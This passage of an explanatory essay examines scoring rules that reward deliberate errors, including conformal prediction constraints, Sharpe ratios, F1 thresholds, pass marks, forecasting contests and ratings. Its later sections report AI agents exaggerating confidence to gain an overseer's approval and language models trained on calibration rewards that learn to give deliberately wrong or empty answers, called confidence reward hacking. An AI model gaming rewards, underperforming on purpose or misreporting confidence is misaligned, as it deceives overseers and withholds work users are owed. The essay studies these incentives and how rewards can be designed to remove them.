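Gui and colleagues compare the forecaster with the oracle by counting the forecasts on which exactly one of them hits. They prove that the smallest count any method can guarantee is of order $T^{\max\{1/2,\,\beta\}}$. Up to $\beta=1/2$, the count grows like $\sqrt T$ because the forecaster has to learn the distribution from data. Above $1/2$, the constraint forces a count of order $T^\beta$, even if the forecaster already knows the distribution.

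The change comes at $1/2$ because chance variation in the number of misses grows like $\sqrt T$. With a 10% target, an oracle's number of misses in 250,000 forecasts typically differs from 25,000 by about 150. If $\beta$ is 0.3 and $\kappa$ is 0.5, the constraint allows a difference of about 3,000, so it almost never matters. If $\beta$ is 0.7, it allows only about 21, so the forecaster has to keep offsetting chance variation.

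Gui and colleagues also give a method that achieves the best possible rate. It uses ordinary conformal prediction unless the next result could break the constraint. If another miss would make the total number of misses too high, it predicts every possible value. If another hit would leave the total too low, it predicts the empty set. In both cases, the forecaster discards a sensible set it has already computed because of its past hits and misses.

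Suppose a forecaster knows the exact 90% prediction set each day but must always keep its number of misses within 1 of the target, which is 10% of the days so far. If it misses on the first day, its next eight sets must include every possible outcome. Over a long record, about 31% of its sets must include every outcome and 3% must be empty, so it replaces about 34% of the exact sets. About 6% of its hits and misses then differ from those it would have had with the exact sets.

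The adaptive method of Gibbs and Candès does worse than this under the same constraint, even if its step size shrinks over time. Its disagreement with the oracle grows like $T^{(1+\beta)/2}$, because it changes the width after every result, even when the constraint is not close to being violated. The table compares the two methods' growth rates.

| Strictness $\beta$ | Allowed difference from 25,000 misses, with $\kappa=0.5$ | Growth in disagreement when the record becomes 100 times longer: best method | Same growth: adaptive method with shrinking steps |
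|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3,000 | 10 times | 20 times |
| 0.5 | 250 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.7 | 21 | 25 times | 50 times |

Gui and colleagues ran 500 simulations of 250,000 forecasts each, and the results matched these rates. At $\beta=0.3$, enforcing the constraint cost almost nothing.

The theorem compares forecasters by their hits and misses, not by the size of their sets. A set that contains every possible outcome counts as a disagreement with the oracle only when the oracle's set would have missed, which happens 10% of the time, but it is uninformative every time to someone who has to act on it.

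### Why use such a rule at all?

The adaptive method's guarantee needs no assumption about how the data arise, so it holds even when conditions change without warning. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of share prices, with a target of 90% coverage. During the 2008 financial crisis, a method with a fixed level failed to cover the volatility of Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, while the adaptive method stayed close to 90%. They also predicted county vote totals in the 2020 US presidential election, ordering the counties from east to west to imitate reporting on election night. Whenever the results moved to a new time zone, coverage dropped sharply with the fixed method but not with the adaptive one.

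In these cases, a run of misses was evidence that the sets had become too narrow, so widening them was a correction. It is difficult to keep responding to real change without also responding to luck.

Angelopoulos and colleagues do this by shrinking the step size as the record grows, for example in proportion to $t^{-0.6}$. Long-run coverage still approaches the target on any sequence of bounded errors. If the data are stable and the right width is unique, the width settles at that value. They prove that with a constant step the width never settles. Even when the data are independent draws from one distribution and the forecasting model is fixed, sets with 0% and 100% coverage keep recurring, though they do not establish how often. Small steps make the width slow to respond to a late change, so Angelopoulos and colleagues also let the operator increase the step size again when the data seem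 to have shifted.

The method of Liang and colleagues distinguishes real change from chance more directly. It keeps its threshold fixed for a block of forecasts, then re-estimates it from the errors in that block. Each block is three times as long as the one before. After every result, the method checks whether the miss rate over any recent stretch differs from the target by more than chance would explain. If it does, the method ends the block early and starts again with a short one, so it soon has a threshold based on fresh data. A few unlucky misses in the middle of a block therefore don't change the next prediction set.

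Another way to rule out useless sets is to score their widths with the *pinball loss*. For a 90% target, the loss is 0.9 for each unit by which a set's half-width falls short of the actual error and 0.1 for each unit by which it exceeds it. Suppose the agent's errors are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10 units. Over ten days, a constant half-width of 9 has an expected total loss of 4.5, while a half-width of 50 on nine days and 0 on the other has one of 45. The total is the sum of the daily losses, so a past miss does not change which width is best today.

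Regret here is the forecaster's total pinball loss minus that of the best constant width. Podkopaev and colleagues use a bound on regret to show that their method is not trivial, but they have to prove its coverage separately because low regret does not guarantee the right coverage. For example, if every error is 10 units, a forecaster whose half-width stays slightly above 10 but shrinks toward it has little regret but never misses.

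Liu and colleagues close this gap with a stricter quantity, the *linearized regret*:

$$\sum_t g_t\,(b_t-u),$$

where $b_t$ is the half-width, $u$ is any constant width to compare it with, and $g_t$ is $\alpha$ after a hit and $-(1-\alpha)$ after a miss. The forecaster that never misses has $g_t=0.1$ every day, so its linearized regret against a half-width of 9 grows by more than 0.1 a day. Liu and colleagues prove that a suitable limit on linearized regret implies the right long-run coverage, provided that the errors do not grow too fast. Since linearized regret is never smaller than ordinary regret, the same limit also rules out the everything-or-nothing rule.

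The original guarantee depends on infinite sets, so an operator who bans them loses it. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (Tu and Giesecke, 2026) presents a method that forecasts one unit, such as a Tokyo share, using recent errors on several hundred similar units. When the working level gets too low, the method uses the largest of those errors as the half-width instead of using an infinite set. This finite set can miss, so the level can keep falling and the proof no longer works. To restore the guarantee, Tu and Giesecke have to make an assumption about the data, that the widest set misses less often than the target rate. This is plausible if the unit resembles the others, since with 500 of them the widest set would miss about 0.2% of the time.

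### Compensation by design and by choice

The adaptive method compensates for errors because its designers wrote the update that way. Like the rule of Perdomo and Recht, it has no separate estimate of today's risk to override, so its wide sets are not offsetting errors in the strict sense. The method of Gui and colleagues comes closer, because it computes an ordinary set and then overrides it to protect the error count. But anyone can read in the code when an override applies and count how often that happens.

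An agent that chooses its own sets and is scored on how close its miss rate is to 10% can do the same without being told to. Suppose it has missed 12 times in 100 forecasts. If its next 20 sets include every possible outcome, it will have 12 misses in 120, or 10%. If it has missed only once in 100 forecasts, it can give ten empty sets and finish with 11 misses in 110. Those ten sets are offsetting errors, because the agent knows each one will be wrong.

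Fixed error rates also apply to systems that decide when to answer. In *Online selective conformal inference*, Humbert, Gazin and colleagues (2025) study classifiers that may abstain and must keep the error rate among their answers at a target such as 10%. Coverage of 90% across all cases does not guarantee this. Suppose a system sorts 100 cases into two classes, its prediction sets include the true class in 90 of them, and it answers only when the set contains a single class. A set with both classes always includes the true one, so if the system answers 50 cases and has no empty sets, all ten misses are among those 50 and its error rate is 20%.

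Humbert and colleagues therefore update the threshold only when the system answers. In one demonstration, the system flags pictures of cats in a stream that also contains cars and trucks, with a target of 10% wrong flags. Among 20 pictures, it raises eight flags, one of them wrong. A wrong flag raises the evidence needed for the next one, and a correct flag lowers it. As a result, the system can treat two identical pictures differently, depending on whether its earlier flags were right.

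Humbert and colleagues warn that the average error rate can look satisfactory even when the chance of an error at each step is far too high or too low. They also measure the chance of an error on each answered case, given the past, and use steps that shrink as the number of answers grows. When the data are stable enough, this chance approaches the target too, and earlier flags have less and less influence on the next one.

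## Do ratios, pass marks and rankings create the same incentive?

The demand agent's signed average and a coverage target both have a target value, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Ratios, pass marks and rankings have no such value, because a higher result is supposed to be better. The agent's past results can still change which action scores best next. Depending on the type of score, an agent may gain by choosing a result that is certain to be worse, by taking more risk, or only by saving effort.

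### Returns divided by their variability

Investors often rank fund managers by the *Sharpe ratio*, the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. Losing most of a large gain can raise a manager's ratio. Suppose the safe asset pays nothing and a manager has earned 1, 2, 1 and 2 percent. A fifth return of 10 percent makes the average 3.2 and the standard deviation 3.43, for a ratio of about 0.93. A fifth return of 1.5 percent makes the average 1.5 and the standard deviation 0.45, for a ratio of about 3.35.

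If the manager can choose the next return with certainty and the record is positive on average, the best choice is

$$r^*=\frac{\sum_s r_s^2}{\sum_s r_s},$$

where $r_s$ are the past returns. Here that is 10/6, or 1.67 percent, and anything higher lowers the ratio. After returns of 8, 12, 8 and 12 percent, the ranking of the two options reverses: a return of 10 now gives a ratio of 5.59 and a return of 1.5 gives 2.16. The Sharpe ratio therefore rewards a real error, and whether it does so depends on the record. But the error doesn't offset an earlier one. A manager with weak past returns does best by adding another weak return.

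*Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) shows how heavily the Sharpe ratio penalizes large gains. Its example uses hypothetical analysts who know each year which half of the companies in an industry will do better, and who bet on that half against the other. Between 1981 and 1999, such an analyst would have earned about 64% a year in a typical industry and never lost money. Yet a fund split equally among these analysts would have had a Sharpe ratio of only 4.26, because the size of the gains varied from year to year.

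A manager can sell call options, which give the buyer any gains above a set level in exchange for a fee. In one of the paper's examples, selling a single type of call option raises an index's Sharpe ratio from 0.631 to 0.731 and requires no skill. The amount of return sacrificed depends on how often the evaluator measures. A fund with a monthly ratio of 0.6 would give up about 5% of its average return to maximise a ratio computed from monthly figures, but more than 60% if the evaluator used annual figures.

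Once part of the record exists, the manager can also adjust how much to borrow. Borrowing to invest more raises the expected return and the risk in the same proportion. Goetzmann and colleagues prove that, after a history with a positive average return $\bar x_h$ and Sharpe ratio $S_h$, the manager should aim for a future average of

$$\bar x_f=\bar x_h\,\frac{1+1/S_h^2}{1+1/S_*^2},$$

where $S_*$ is the best ratio available from now on. Take a best ratio of 0.6 and past returns with a standard deviation of 15%. A manager who has averaged 14% should then aim for 8%, while one who has averaged 2% should aim for 30%. If the past average is negative, the manager should borrow as much as possible. The clients' tolerance for risk is the same in every case.

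There is some evidence that managers respond to this part of the incentive, which concerns risk. *Implications of Sharpe Ratio as a Performance Measure in Multi-Period Settings* also predicts more risk after a bad start and less after a good one, and finds the prediction consistent with observed behaviour. But Goetzmann and colleagues cite studies with conflicting results. One found that mutual funds with a poor first half of the year became more volatile in the second, and another disputed this using daily data. A third found that hedge funds took more risk when they trailed other funds, but not when they trailed a fixed benchmark. That pattern is more consistent with funds competing against each other than with funds trying to raise their Sharpe ratios.

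### A performance measure that resists manipulation

*Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch, 2007) shows that managers can game many popular measures substantially even when trading is expensive. Maillard (2017) summarises their three general methods in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk*. A manager can reshape the distribution of returns, for example by selling options; change strategy partway through, which exploits measures that treat all returns as draws from one unchanging distribution; or trade in ways that make the evaluator's estimates wrong.

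Their alternative is

$$\hat\Theta=\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,\Delta t}\,\ln\left[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{1+r_t}{1+r_{f,t}}\right)^{1-\gamma}\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the fund's return in period $t$, $r_{f,t}$ is the safe return, $\Delta t$ is the length of a period in years and $\gamma$ sets the penalty for risk. The result reads as a yearly rate of return, namely the riskless rate above the safe asset that would be as good as the fund's record.

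With $\gamma=3$, annual periods and a safe return of zero, the record of 1, 2, 1, 2 and 10 percent scores 2.99%, and the same record with a final return of 1.5 percent scores 1.49%. A larger final gain gives a higher score whatever the earlier returns were, because each return has a separate term in the sum inside the logarithm. The measure therefore ranks records as an additive score would.

Unlike the Sharpe ratio, this measure requires the evaluator to choose $\gamma$. Maillard notes that for normally distributed returns the penalty is $\gamma/2$ times the variance. Suppose one fund earns 8% above the safe rate with a volatility of 20%, and another earns 4.5% with a volatility of 10%. With $\gamma=2$ the first fund scores 4% and the second 3.5%, but with $\gamma=3$ they score 2% and 3%. Goetzmann and his co-authors suggest values of 2 or 3, so the choice can determine which fund scores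 higher. The measure is close to one that the rating firm Morningstar uses to compare funds.

### When a bad record lowers the bar

Evaluators often use the *F1 score* for systems that look for rare cases, such as fraudulent payments. It combines precision, the share of flagged items that are real cases, with recall, the share of real cases that the system flags. If $a$ is the number of correct flags and $b$ is the number of real cases plus the number of flags, then

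$$F_1=\frac{2a}{b}.$$

Consider the next item, which has probability $p$ of being a real case. Compared with leaving it alone, flagging it adds 1 to $b$ and, on average, $p$ to $a$. Adding $p$ to the top of the fraction $a/b$ and 1 to the bottom raises it only if $p$ is greater than $a/b$, which is half of the current F1. (A real case also adds 1 to $b$ whether or not the system flags it, but in a long record this hardly matters.)

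Suppose a system has flagged 70 items, 60 of them correctly, and there were 80 real cases. Its F1 is 0.8, so it should flag another item only if the probability that it is a real case is above half that, or 0.4. If only 20 of the 70 flags had been correct, its F1 would be 0.27 and the threshold would be about 0.13. An item with a 30% chance of being a real case is therefore worth flagging only if the system has the lower score.

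The bar depends on F1, not on which kind of mistake lowered it. The second system missed 60 cases and raised 50 false alarms. Another system, with only 30 real cases to find, raised 120 flags, 20 of them correct, so it missed 10 cases and raised 100 false alarms. It has the same F1 and therefore the same low bar. It should keep flagging freely even though false alarms are its main problem, whereas offsetting them would mean flagging less.

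Flagging an item that is certainly not a real case can only add to $b$, so F1 never rewards it, and the harm is limited to uncertain items. If a miss and a false alarm do equal damage, the right bar for flagging is 0.5. A system that maximises F1 sets its bar at half of F1, which can never exceed 0.5, so it will flag too many items in such a task, especially when its record is poor.

The half-F1 rule is best known for a fixed collection of items. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved that with calibrated probabilities the best threshold is half of the best achievable F1, and that a classifier with no information should flag everything. If 5% of the items are real cases, such a classifier would assign each item a probability of 5%. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.095, so the threshold is 0.048, just below that probability. *An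 interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives a similar rule for a related measure, using half the precision instead of half the F1. Replacing F1 with that measure would therefore still leave a threshold that moves with past results.

Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues turned the rule into an algorithm for items that arrive one at a time in *Online F-Measure Optimization* (2015). After each item, the algorithm resets the threshold to half of the F1 so far. They note that the best prediction depends on the whole history of observations and decisions. They also prove that the threshold converges to the best fixed one if the items are independent draws from one distribution. In that case, past results matter most early on, when a few unlucky ones can change F1 a lot.

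The same reasoning covers most scores that an evaluator computes from counts of correct and incorrect answers. *A General Online Algorithm for Optimizing Complex Performance Metrics* (Kotłowski, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that recalculates after every item how much one more miss or false alarm would change the final score, and weights the two errors accordingly. The weights stay constant for plain accuracy, but for F1 and many other scores they depend on the counts so far. On highly variable data, however, the algorithm could do better by ignoring the labels it had seen and relying only on its estimated probabilities.

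### Passing with seven out of ten

A pass mark rewards more risk or less effort. Suppose an agent must get at least seven of ten tasks right to pass and has three left. A careful method gets each task right with probability 0.7, independently of the others. A shortcut is equally likely to work on all three or fail on all three. The careful method gets 2.1 tasks right on average and the shortcut 1.5.

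| Right so far, out of seven | Chance of passing with the careful method | Chance of passing with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 97% | 50% |
| 5 | 78% | 50% |
| 4 | 34% | 50% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% |

An agent with four right answers must get all three remaining tasks right to pass, so it should take the shortcut. One with five or six should be careful. An agent with seven has already passed and one with three can no longer pass, so either should stop trying if it has any reason to save effort.

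A deliberate wrong answer gains the agent nothing in any row, since an extra right answer can never turn a pass into a fail. That changes when the agent can move work between periods. In his Nobel lecture, Holmstrom (2018) describes a salesperson who gets a bonus for reaching a monthly target. Near the end of the month, if they have already reached the target or can no longer reach it, they may delay sales to get a head start on next month's target. The customer waits, and the firm may lose the sale.

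Holmstrom also gives the best case for a pass mark, an example from the economist James Mirrlees. A worker chooses an effort level once, and output equals effort plus normally distributed noise. The employer pays a fixed wage unless output falls below a very low cutoff, and then punishes severely. A result that low is overwhelming evidence of low effort, so the threat motivates the worker even though the employer almost never has to carry it out. By lowering the cutoff and making the punishment harsher, the employer can get as close as it likes to the outcome it would get by observing effort directly. But the scheme performs poorly if the worker can see how output is developing and adjust effort in response. A pass mark is therefore safer when the agent doesn't know its running score.

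### Why pay every sale the same?

With a fixed payment per sale, total pay is a sum with fixed weights, so past sales don't change what the next one earns. In *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987) asked when such pay is the best of all possible schemes, including those that depend on the order of events.

In their simplest model, as Holmstrom describes it, the agent sells one unit or nothing in each period. It sees the full history before choosing its effort, and the employer pays at the end based on the whole sequence of sales. The best scheme is a base payment plus the same bonus for every sale, and the agent chooses the same effort in every period. If there are several kinds of result, the employer counts each kind separately and pays a fixed amount for each result of that kind.

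The proof assumes that the agent's dislike of risk doesn't change with its wealth. Its utility from money $w$ is then exponential, $-e^{-\rho w}$, where $\rho$ measures the dislike of risk. If the agent has already earned $E$ and may earn $x$ more,

$$-e^{-\rho(E+x)}=e^{-\rho E}\,\bigl(-e^{-\rho x}\bigr).$$

Past earnings act as a positive multiplier, like the one in Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's result, so they can't change which future the agent prefers.

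Other utilities lack this property. An agent with logarithmic utility and 100 dollars would refuse an even chance of gaining 60 or losing 40, but with 200 dollars it would accept. So even under linear pay, it would take more risk after earning more. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that effort costs the agent money, or something it values like money. If effort were simply unpleasant, an agent that had earned a lot might no longer find the next bonus worth the effort.

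These assumptions are needed to show that linear pay is *best*, but a fixed price per result removes the jump in pay at the target even without them. Whether an employer should want to remove the jump depends on what the agent can do. In one model in the survey *Contracting with Moral Hazard* (Georgiadis, 2022), the agent can add pure noise to its results at no cost, and linear pay is again optimal because it gives the agent nothing to gain from gambling. In another, the agent controls both the average and the spread of its results, and the best contract pays a bonus above a threshold.

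### Attaching a permission to an honest score

A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best policy only if the forecaster gains nothing else from the report. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study what happens when the same report also earns permission to act. An AI agent privately knows the probability $p$ that a proposed action will succeed, and it reports a confidence $r$. It receives a proper score for accuracy, and its overseer approves the action if the report is high enough. Under the Brier score, the agent maximises

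$$-\beta\,(r-p)^2+\gamma\,q(r),$$

where $q(r)$ is the probability of approval, $\gamma$ is what approval is worth to the agent and $\beta$ is the weight on accuracy.

Suppose the overseer wants to approve actions with at least a 40% chance of success, and $\gamma/\beta$ is 0.09. An agent will then exaggerate by up to 0.3 to get approval, since $0.3^2=0.09$. If the overseer sets the bar at 0.4, every agent whose chance of success is between 0.1 and 0.4 reports 0.4, and the overseer approves actions that will usually fail. If it sets the bar at 0.7, agents whose chance is below 0.4 report honestly, because the penalty for exaggerating that much outweighs the benefit of approval. Those between 0.4 and 0.7 report 0.7 and those above 0.7 report honestly, so the overseer approves exactly the actions it wanted to.

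Lovén and Tarkoma prove that such a bar exists for every strictly proper score, provided that approval isn't worth too much. In the example, $\gamma/\beta$ can be at most 0.36, because otherwise an agent whose confidence is below 0.4 could gain by claiming certainty. The right bar doesn't depend on how common good and bad actions are.

The reports are no longer honest, and no approval rule that sorts the agents perfectly can avoid this. A straight-line rule, under which each extra point of confidence adds the same chance of approval, would shift every report by a constant under the Brier score, which a reader could subtract. But a straight line can't approve everyone above 40% and nobody below. With the bar at 0.7, a reader who sees a report of 0.7 can't tell a 41% chance from a 69% one. If probabilities are spread evenly, actions reported at 0.7 succeed 55% of the time. The overseer could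 restore honesty by deducting exactly what approval is worth to the agent, but the approvals would be no better than before.

The model covers a single report, so the agent isn't exaggerating in response to its record. The record can matter when approval depends on a total of proper scores. Suppose an overseer approves any agent whose Brier scores over ten forecasts add up to at most 2. An agent has one forecast left, about an event with a 70% chance. If its total is 1.5, an honest report of 0.7 adds 0.09 or 0.49, so it passes either way, while a report of 0.8 would fail if the event didn't happen. If its total is 1.95, the honest report is certain to fail, but a report of 0.8 adds only 0.04 if the event happens, so it passes with probability 0.7. The pass mark then gives the agent a reason to misreport, even though an honest report would give it the best expected Brier score.

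### Contests with one winner

A prize for the best forecaster acts as a pass mark that depends on rivals' results. Suppose ten forecasters compete on a single event and nine of them honestly report 60%. If the tenth does the same, all ten tie and each has a one-in-ten chance of the prize. If the tenth reports 61%, it wins outright whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. Rivals who expect this will make even more extreme forecasts. *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* (2020) gives the example of a contest question about Joe Biden's margin in Georgia. A close race was the most likely result, but most forecasters would predict one, so a more extreme forecast might have a better chance of first place.

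The same post notes that this effect is larger when there are fewer questions, and a commenter involved with the forecasting site Metaculus thought that more than twenty would probably be enough. That may be true at the start of a contest, but having many questions doesn't remove the incentive at the end. Suppose two forecasters both believe that the last event has a 70% chance, and one trails by 0.2 in total Brier score. If the leader reports 70%, the other is certain to lose by reporting the same. Reporting 100% would make up at most 0.09, but reporting 50% would make up 0.24 if the event doesn't happen, which gives a 30% chance of winning. The forecaster who is behind should therefore report 50% despite believing 70%, however many questions came before.

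The post's proposed repair is to give out the prize by lottery, with more tickets for better scores. Jens Witkowski and colleagues designed a contest that makes this exact. For each event, one of the $n$ forecasters wins a point at random, and forecaster $i$ wins it with probability

$$\frac1n\left(1+S_i-\bar S_{-i}\right),$$

where $S_i$ is the forecaster's own proper score, scaled to run from 0 to 1 with higher values better, and $\bar S_{-i}$ is the average score of the others. The forecaster with the most points at the end takes the prize. These probabilities always add up to 1, and each rises in a straight line with the forecaster's own score, so an honest report gives the best chance of the point.

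This also works for a forecaster who is behind. A better score raises the forecaster's chance of winning the point and lowers every rival's chance by the same amount, and winning a point is never worse for the forecaster than a rival winning it. If the events are independent, the standings affect only how much the point matters.

The lottery encourages honest forecasts but makes the result depend more on luck. In a contest of ten forecasters, someone who believes 70% but reports 50% lowers their chance of the point by only 0.4 percentage points. The reward for careful work is therefore small, and over a few events the best forecaster will often lose. According to the 2020 post, forecasters may not bother if their chances in the lottery are too similar, and the original problem returns if the lottery favours the top scores too strongly.

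### Losing to get an easier contest

Chess and many online games rate players by adding points for a win and subtracting points for a loss, with larger changes for surprising results. In the common Elo system, the change is $K(S-E)$, where $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $E$ is the expected result given both ratings, and $K$ is a step size such as 32.

A deliberate loss never helps a player who only wants a high rating. Suppose a player rated 1800 meets two opponents with the same rating and could beat both. Two wins would raise the player's rating to about 1831. If the player loses the first game on purpose, the rating drops to 1784. Winning the second game then earns 16.7 points instead of 15.3, but the extra points make up only a small part of the loss, and the player finishes at about 1801.

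Losing is worthwhile when a low rating gives access to something better. If a tournament has a prize for players under 1800, a player rated 1810 can lose to an equal opponent, drop to 1794 and enter as one of the favourites. A player rated 1700 can enter anyway and gains nothing by losing. The reward for this real error depends on the player's history, but the player is lowering a rating that was too high rather than making up for an earlier mistake.

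Handicaps reward playing badly on purpose even without a cutoff. Suppose a golfer's handicap is the average number of strokes over par in the last four rounds, and the organisers subtract it from the golfer's score in the final. Playing one casual round six strokes worse on purpose adds 1.5 strokes to the handicap, whatever the other three scores were. This is worthwhile as long as the golfer cares more about the final than the casual round. If the handicap used only the best two of the four rounds, playing a round badly would help only if that round would otherwise have been one of the best two.

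## Do AI systems make deliberate errors to improve a score?

The most direct test of whether AI systems offset their errors would give an agent a running score in which errors can cancel out, let it make a mistake, and check whether its next output is worse than it could have produced. None of the experiments described here does exactly that. Some give a model a reason to err but no record of earlier errors, while others show it a record but offer no reward. A bookkeeping test from 2025 comes closest to combining a reason to err with a record of earlier errors.

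### Rewards that teach wrong answers

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. A lucky guess earns as much reward as a well-founded answer, and the models tend to become overconfident. Some developers therefore also ask the model to state its confidence, and reward it for being calibrated. But the model controls both the answer and the confidence, so it can improve its calibration by deliberately giving a wrong answer.

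Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, describe such rewards with two functions. A model that states a confidence of $c$ earns $f(c)$ if its answer is right and $g(c)$ if it is wrong. One option is to give a point for a right answer and subtract $k$ times the Brier score of the stated confidence:

$$f(c)=1-k(1-c)^2,\qquad g(c)=-k\,c^2.$$

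Once the model has settled on an answer, it maximizes its expected reward by stating its real chance of being right, because the Brier score is proper. If that chance is $p$, the expected reward is $p-k\,p(1-p)$. Suppose $k=2$ and the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. Giving that answer with 30% confidence earns −0.12 on average, while writing nonsense with 0% confidence earns exactly 0, so the model does better by deliberately giving a wrong answer. With $k=2$, this is true whenever the model's best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. With $k=1$, the expected reward is $p^2$, so the best answer in this example earns 0.09 on average and nonsense still earns 0.

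Tan and colleagues call this behaviour *confidence reward hacking*. It differs from offsetting because the wrong answer doesn't offset an earlier mistake, and the incentive is the same on every question. A model can also acquire the habit without planning anything, because reinforcement learning makes better-rewarded outputs more frequent.

The paper proves that a reward favours both honest confidence and the best available answer exactly when it meets three conditions:

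1. The slopes of the two functions satisfy $\dfrac{f'(c)}{c-1}=\dfrac{g'(c)}{c}$ at every confidence $c$. Call this common value $h(c)$.
2. $h(c)$ is never positive.
3. As $c$ approaches 0, $f(c)$ is at least as large as $g(c)$.

Under the first two conditions, the expected reward changes with the stated confidence $c$ at the rate $(c-p)\,h(c)$, so it never falls as $c$ rises towards the real chance $p$ and never rises once $c$ passes $p$. Reporting $c=p$ therefore maximizes the expected reward, and if $h(c)$ is always negative, it is the only report that does.

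The third condition covers the model's choice of answer. When a model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward grows with its chance of being right, $p$, at the rate $f(p)-g(p)$. Under the first two conditions, $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises as confidence grows. So if a right answer earns at least as much reward as a wrong one at a confidence near 0, it also does at every higher confidence.

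Under the Brier reward, a right answer given with a confidence of 0 earns $1-k$ and a wrong one earns 0. The weight $k$ must therefore not exceed 1, because otherwise the penalty for a right answer given with no confidence is larger than the reward of 1 for being right.

A logarithmic score cannot meet the third condition at any weight, because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 0. A developer can still use one by not allowing very low stated confidences. With a weight of $1/\ln 202$, or about 0.19, an agent gains nothing by answering wrongly as long as its stated confidence is at least 1/203.

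### How much accuracy did the models lose?

Tan and colleagues trained small language models with rewards that met the conditions and rewards that did not. In one of their datasets, a model must answer questions from supplied documents. They removed two documents at random from each question, which makes the question harder if those documents were relevant. The table gives the accuracy of the three-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model after training on this dataset.

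| Reward during training | Meets the conditions? | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Yes | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier, weight 1 | Yes | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and Brier, weight 2 | No | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic, weight 0.19 | Above a confidence of 1/203 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| Correctness and logarithmic, weight 1 | No | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
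| Brier alone | No | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the Brier weight reduced the model's right answers by about 16% on easy questions and 53% on hard ones. This fits the arithmetic, since a wrong answer earns a higher expected reward only when the model has less than a 50% chance of being right. With the logarithmic reward at a weight of 1, that threshold rises to about 65%, and this reward reduced right answers more. Towards the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" and stated a confidence of 0.

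Many users would rather read "Unknown" than a confident guess, so the lost accuracy overstates the harm. But the runs with other rewards show that the model was giving up on questions it could have learned to answer. Tan and colleagues also warn that a developer may overlook the problem, because overall accuracy can still rise during training if a model abandons only the hardest questions and improves on the rest.

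The size of the effect varied widely, even for the same model. On DeepMath-103K, a set of mathematics problems, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 fell to almost zero with a Brier weight of 2. On another mathematics set, BigMath, the same reward barely changed the model's accuracy. Accuracy on the hard BigMath problems was 31.9%, compared with 32.3% after training on correctness alone, although a wrong answer must have earned a higher reward on many of them.

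For the other two models, a stronger incentive to fail did not always lead to worse results either. Gemma 4 E2B, trained on the document questions, got 6.7% of the hard ones right with a Brier weight of 2 and 16.9% with correctness alone. It got 18.1% with the full logarithmic reward, even though that reward gives a stronger incentive to fail. Qwen 3, with four billion parameters, learned the DeepMath problems about as well with the logarithmic reward as with the safe ones. The conditions can be used to tell whether an incentive is present, but not to predict in which training runs the model will learn to exploit it, and Tan and colleagues leave that question open.

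Even a safe reward can give a model little reason to attempt a hard question. With a Brier weight of 1, an honest attempt with a 5% chance of success earns 0.0025 on average, a twentieth of what it earns when only correctness counts. Qwen 3 declined to answer 27% of the hard document questions before training. After training, it declined 6% when rewarded for correctness alone, 25% with a Brier weight of 1, 53% with a weight of 2 and 66% with the full logarithmic reward.

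### Losing accuracy without hacking

Damani, Puri and colleagues raised this worry before these experiments. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), they proposed the reward with a Brier weight of 1 and asked whether a model might learn to give "answers certain to be wrong". They proved that a model would gain nothing by doing so, and that the same holds for other bounded proper scores if a right answer earns enough points. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model trained this way on 20,000 document questions got 62.1% of its test questions right, compared with 63.0% after training on correctness alone. Its expected calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.03.

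The same reward did reduce accuracy in another laboratory. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) used it to train Qwen3-8B. The model solved 32.8% of problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 40.0% for a model trained on correctness alone. Across five sets of problems, the difference was much smaller, 56.5% against 57.4%.

They prove, under some assumptions, that changes that make an overconfident model more accurate tend to make it less calibrated, and vice versa. Training on both goals at once can therefore hold back accuracy. This explanation does not depend on wrong answers being rewarded, so a fall in accuracy alone is weak evidence of reward hacking. Tan and colleagues have stronger evidence because they compared safe and unsafe rewards on the same model and data, and because some of the failures took the form that the unsafe rewards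 favour, an empty answer with a confidence of 0.

Ma and colleagues designed a reward that depends partly on the model's other answers, which makes it more like the demand agent's. The model answers each question eight times. The target for its stated confidence in an answer is a mixture of that answer's correctness, coded 1 or 0, and the share of all eight answers that were right. The confidence part of the reward is minus the distance between the stated confidence and this target.

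Suppose the target were only the share of the eight answers that were right, the model always stated 50% confidence, and seven of the answers included four right ones. If the eighth answer were also right, the share would be 62.5% and every stated confidence would be off by 12.5 points. If it were wrong, the share would be exactly 50%, so the confidence reward would be higher.

The model can't use this, because it writes the eight answers separately and doesn't know how the others turned out. Ma and colleagues also keep the two rewards separate during training. The confidence reward changes only how the model writes its confidence, and the correctness reward changes only how it reasons and answers, so the model earns no reward for making its confidence look right by answering wrongly.

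Without this separation, average accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and expected calibration error rose from 0.128 to 0.258. The experiment did not test whether the model was failing on purpose, and the conflict between the two goals could explain the whole difference.

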